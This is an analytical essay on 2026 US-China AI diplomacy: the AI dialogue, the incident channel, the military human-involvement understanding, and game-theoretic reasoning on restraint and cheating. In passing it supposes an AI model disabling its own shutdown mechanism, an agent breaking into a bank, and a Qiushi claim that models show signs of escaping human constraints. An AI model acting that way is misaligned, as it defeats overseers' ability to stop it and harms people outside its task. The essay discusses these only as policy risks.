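Fear of an uncontrollable AI could help cooperation if nothing comparable to deterrence can make such an AI tolerable, because governments that fear one would then have to prevent it. Deterrence let nuclear states feel safe enough without disarming, and Rendall argues that this is partly why the bomb survives. People believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, though a war that did happen would be far worse. If the risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, an illustrative figure, war would be unlikely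 during any one leader's term but would have a 63 per cent chance of happening within a century. Each generation enjoys the benefits and leaves most of the danger to later ones.

### When the danger comes from one's own laboratory

The best argument that AI agreements should be easier than nuclear ones is that a government that fears losing control of AI has reason to fear its own project as well as its rival's. A government that fears nuclear war, by contrast, is afraid of what its rival might decide to do. Its own missiles make it feel safer, and giving them up means relying on the rival. Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, writes that no state has an interest in a technology "that no one can control", and that all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit superintelligence. Miotti (2026) makes the same appeal to national interest in *We Need an International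 Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*.

The argument is even stronger when applied to cheating. A country that hid ten atomic bombs from treaty inspectors would still control them, whereas a country that secretly built a superintelligence it could not control would endanger itself. Suppose a successful cheat doubles a country's payoff from 1 to 2, and an accident reduces it to 0. If hidden bombs carry a 1 per cent risk of such an accident, the expected payoff from cheating is 1.98. If a hidden AI project carries a 60 per cent risk, the expected payoff is 0.8, and the country does better to keep the agreement.

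A rival would not need to watch such a country closely or trust its good will. New evidence could also influence both governments at once. If researchers showed that a certain kind of system always escaped control, Washington and Beijing would each have a reason to abandon it before any negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe think accidents are probably harder to prevent with AI than with nuclear weapons, because bombs and reactors do not adapt. If so, a state that understood this would find a secret AI project less attractive than a secret nuclear arsenal.

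All of this depends on a government believing that its own project, and not just its rival's, would probably fail. Even then, it may take the risk if it expects its rival to go ahead.

A danger may also fail to deter people if it comes in small steps. Rendall quotes an analogy from the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the one below, except the top rung, which explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. If each rung had a 5 per cent chance of being the top one, a climber who looked only one step ahead would probably keep going, even though climbing ten rungs would carry a 40 per cent risk of disaster.

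Sverdlovsk is perhaps the closest historical parallel. A secret Soviet anthrax programme killed Soviet citizens there, and Soviet leaders knew the cause. They moved production to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, rather than end it. The accident was local, and they could tell themselves that better equipment and stricter procedures would prevent another. A government could tell itself the same after any AI accident that left it in control.

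## What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep humans involved in major military decisions. They had not agreed to hold back their most capable AI, and Washington had just made it harder for Chinese companies to use American chips.

### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement and held no second round. That November, Biden and Xi made a statement on human control of nuclear weapons, which required no further meetings to carry out.

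Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and agreed with Xi that the two governments would hold talks on AI. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed this on 19 May, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but did not mention loss of control.

Some specialists were unimpressed by the summit. The sociologist Junmin Wang called it "almost unfruitful" on science and technology in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum hosted by Stanford University.

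The promised AI talks began within trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of talks under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for an incident channel at the meetings before Xi's visit to Washington. The Americans proposed alerts for AI incidents that amounted to national security threats, Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

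### Two versions of the Washington agreement

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Late on the evening of the 25th, the White House released a fact sheet on the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's cabinet, the State Council, published its own version the next day. The table compares the two documents' wording on AI, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

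| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", or SI | AI |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Subject of the dialogue | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

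The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the State Council wrote "AI" throughout. That difference is harmless in itself. The word "incident" matters much more, and neither government defined it in these passages.

The Chinese wording on the dialogue's status was probably more accurate, because almost seven weeks later Bessent told an audience in New York that the two countries were still establishing the dialogue (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*).

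Samm Sacks had suggested that Trump and Xi openly acknowledge that AI endangers both countries, but they did so only in general terms. "Risks" could mean cyberattacks, unemployment or a system that nobody can switch off, so each government would learn little from the two texts about which of these the other fears. Nothing the two governments published made mutual fear of losing control common knowledge in Washington.

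They also disagreed about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control". Three days after the summit, a reporter asked Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. He replied that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel but was willing to keep talking to Washington, as Xinhua reported in *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

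This matters for any later attempt at joint restraint, since a third country could develop what the United States and China had given up. Beijing wants an institution that would include such countries, though it might also favor a UN process because that could dilute American influence. Washington doesn't want one, and Stan reports that it had also asked the G20 to stay out of governing AI.

### The Shenzhen meeting

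Bessent gave the fullest official description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on United States-China Relations. He said its purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

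The two countries would give up little by exchanging testing methods, since neither wants the other to release a dangerous AI system by accident, and the exchange might still be valuable. In the models discussed earlier, restraint could collapse because one government thought a lone project was slightly safer than the other government did. If American and Chinese evaluators ran the same tests and got the same results, their governments would have less reason to disagree about the danger. But better tests could also make each government more confident in its own projects, which would weaken its reasons for restraint.

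Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military uses of AI, and called this one of the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes his explanation, which contains two different rules.

Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a major operation without a human involved. The first statement would rule out a drone choosing and attacking a single vehicle by itself, but the later ones would allow it as long as a commander had approved the operation.

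"Involved" is just as vague. It could describe an officer who spends a day checking an AI-generated list of targets or one who approves the same list in 20 seconds. Udinmwen wrote on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

### What is still not public

There is no public record of a separate session of the AI dialogue in November, although both governments had announced one. They may have counted the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as that session. If so, the exchange of testing practices presumably has not happened yet, since presidents do not usually discuss evaluation methods in detail. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (China Daily, 2026) reports that experts discussed practical ways to conduct the dialogue at an October event at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

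The governments also have not named the officials who will answer the incident channel. Bessent had led the AI talks for the United States, but Trump announced on the last day of Xi's visit that Bessent would not become the administration's AI chief. Trump planned to appoint a separate adviser and create an "AI force", but gave no details, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026). A Chinese official with an urgent incident to report might therefore not know whom to call. The 1963 hotline memorandum was much more specific.

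It is also unclear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger an alert and what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz noted in September. In early October, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) described an incident warning system as something the United States would propose to China, so the details were probably still under negotiation.

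The choice of threshold will determine how relevant the channel is to loss of control. Suppose an American AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese bank. Suppose also that the embarrassment of admitting it would do Washington 1 unit of harm, and that Beijing believing the attack was deliberate would do 10. If a warning would reliably prevent that belief, Washington should send one whenever it sees more than a 10 per cent chance that Beijing would otherwise discover the break-in and blame the American government.

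If a model in an American laboratory disabled its own shutdown mechanism and engineers stopped it before it reached the internet, Beijing would never find out, so there would be no misunderstanding to prevent. A channel for national security threats might never carry news of such an incident, even though it is the more worrying sign of a system escaping control.

Fear of losing control could still give Washington a reason to report the fault. Suppose Chinese laboratories used the same training method, and a warning would reduce the chance of a catastrophe, counted as a loss of 100 points, by 2 percentage points. The warning would then be worth 2 points to Washington, more than it would lose through embarrassment. A government determined to win the race would rather hide both the fault and the training method, so a report would also give Beijing evidence of Washington's intentions that a speech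 cannot. Neither government is known to have sent such a report.

Trump's "joint guardrails" are equally obscure, because no public text lists them or describes what would happen if a country ignored them. They may consist only of the military understanding and the incident channel. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, so his use of the phrase in November sounds like a change of mind.

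### Official fear and official ambition

Xi has repeatedly expressed concern about control of AI. At the White House on 24 September, he urged both countries to keep AI under human control and to communicate better with each other, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump hails 'great friendship'* (2026). In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It also raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and of a threat to human survival. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

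These statements are not direct evidence of payoffs. A country that is behind in AI gains if the country ahead slows down, so Xi would have reason to call for human control of AI while at the White House, whether or not he was afraid of the technology. The Qiushi essay is somewhat better evidence, although Beijing knows that Americans read the journal too. Its main readers are Party officials, and the leadership has little to gain by frightening them about a technology it wants them to promote.

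American officials have been more open about wanting to win. In June, Bessent said the biggest AI risk facing the United States was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). About two weeks before the September summit, he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

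Taken literally, that remark implies that living with a dominant rival would be a very bad outcome. A government that believed this would need much more confidence in China before holding back, even if it fully shared Xi's concern about control.

Bessent's statements are no more reliable a guide to payoffs than Xi's. He made the September remark at an event hosted by Breitbart, a conservative news site, while Trump was using similar warnings against people who wanted to restrict data centres. Politicians may exaggerate their fear of China to get things built, or their fear of AI to slow a competitor.

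On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers had generally been free to rent in other countries' data centres. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He also said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while China tried to build up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

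Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington wants a longer lead, which in Roussel and colleagues' model would make a joint pause harder to sustain. American officials see the lead differently. Bessent called American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This fear of a rival's AI gives the United States a reason to speed up.

China's small orders for the H200 may also suggest that it doesn't expect a lasting agreement on AI, since a government that did would have less need to replace foreign chips at great expense. But after four years of export controls, any government would want its own supply, whatever it thought about superintelligence. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai found that the rivalry over chip controls, leading models and computing infrastructure had not eased, although both sides still saw practical value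 in communicating about AI.

The new restrictions did not stop the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that separation may be why the understanding was possible.

### Where the agreements rank

None of these agreements reaches the two most demanding forms of cooperation, verified limits and a joint halt.

| Agreement | Form of cooperation | What each side gives up |
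|---|---|---|
| Geneva meeting, May 2024 | Talks | Officials' time |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Rule that costs neither side an advantage | An option neither leader seems to have wanted |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Talks | Officials' time and perhaps a little secrecy |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Incident channel, with its details still unpublished | Some embarrassment after an accident |
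| Exchange of testing practices, which Bessent expected in November 2026 | Talks | Knowledge that each wants the other to have |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Rule that costs neither side an advantage, if read loosely | Very little |

The military understanding would rank higher if the two governments adopted the strict version. If an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its operator, a drone that picks its own targets can keep fighting. An army that always kept a human in control would lose that advantage. Its rival would have trouble checking that it had kept to the agreement, since a drone that needs a human's approval may look the same as one that doesn't. The strict version would therefore need verification, much like the limit on autonomous weapons that *GT-HarmBench* treats as a prisoner's dilemma. The loose version requires so little that neither side has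 much reason to cheat.

The United States and China would probably have accepted everything in the table even if neither feared losing control of AI. Even if both preferred racing over parity, they would want to avoid a war that began because one mistook a runaway program for an attack. The 2026 agreements are therefore consistent with mutual fear but are weak evidence of it. They are even weaker evidence that either government now prefers joint restraint to racing alone.

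Supporters of the agreements don't necessarily expect more. Evan Greenberg, the executive vice chair of the National Committee, told the same New York audience as Bessent that rivalry was a feature of the relationship but shouldn't be the only thing defining it. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted talks that left export controls aside. By that standard the two governments had made a good start, but people who want superintelligence stopped would see very little progress.

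### Why it happened in 2026

Alarm about AI grew during the year. Bessent became concerned partly because advanced models had made banks more afraid of an outage that would stop them sending money, according to *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026). In the weeks before the September summit, prominent people in technology and politics called for stricter regulation.

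This helps explain why Bessent wanted an incident channel and proposed using it for national security threats. But a bank that fears an outage is mainly worried about what attackers might do with AI, and those attackers could be in full control of it. This fear can lead the two governments to set up a channel for warnings without giving either one a reason to slow its own laboratories.

The AI dialogue may instead have served the trade relationship, by helping each side show goodwill when concessions on tariffs or minerals would have been expensive. The two countries' fragile trade truce was due to expire in January 2027 (Sedensky, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*). Washington wanted Beijing to keep its promises on rare earths and farm purchases, and Beijing objected to American trade restrictions. Officials held their September AI session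 as part of the trade talks, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was responsible for both subjects.

The timing suggests that the leaders themselves drove these agreements. At their meetings, they promised talks in May, agreed on the dialogue and the channel in September, and reached the military understanding in November. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Bessent boasted that the two countries' leaders had never met so often in one year. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the relationship as "anchored by presidential engagement".

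So many summits put pressure on both governments to produce results, and agreements on AI were among those that required the fewest concessions. In Shenzhen, the two presidents discussed trade but announced nothing specific, so the AI understanding was one of the few things Bessent could present as an achievement. The dates alone don't prove that the summits caused the agreements, however, because governments often save an announcement for a summit whatever their reasons for agreeing.

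Trump also faced pressure at home. State lawmakers were restricting data centres at a record pace, and the midterm elections were due on 3 November. An agreement with Xi let him show concern about AI without imposing rules on American companies, which he did not want to do. This domestic pressure could explain why Washington sought something visible before the elections. It does not explain the November understanding, which came after them, or Beijing's motives.

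The summits and the trade talks explain the timing better than fear does. If fear had determined it, the American side would probably not have left the details of the incident channel unsettled for months. Fear is a more plausible explanation for the choice of subject, because leaders who only needed something to announce could have chosen tourism or student visas. Rivalry explains why the two governments did not agree to more.

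Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they would also have to settle the future of the trade truce. If the truce collapsed but officials still staffed and tested the incident channel, that would suggest that concern about AI can sustain cooperation without a trade truce. If the channel disappeared along with the truce, it was probably little more than part of the trade negotiations.
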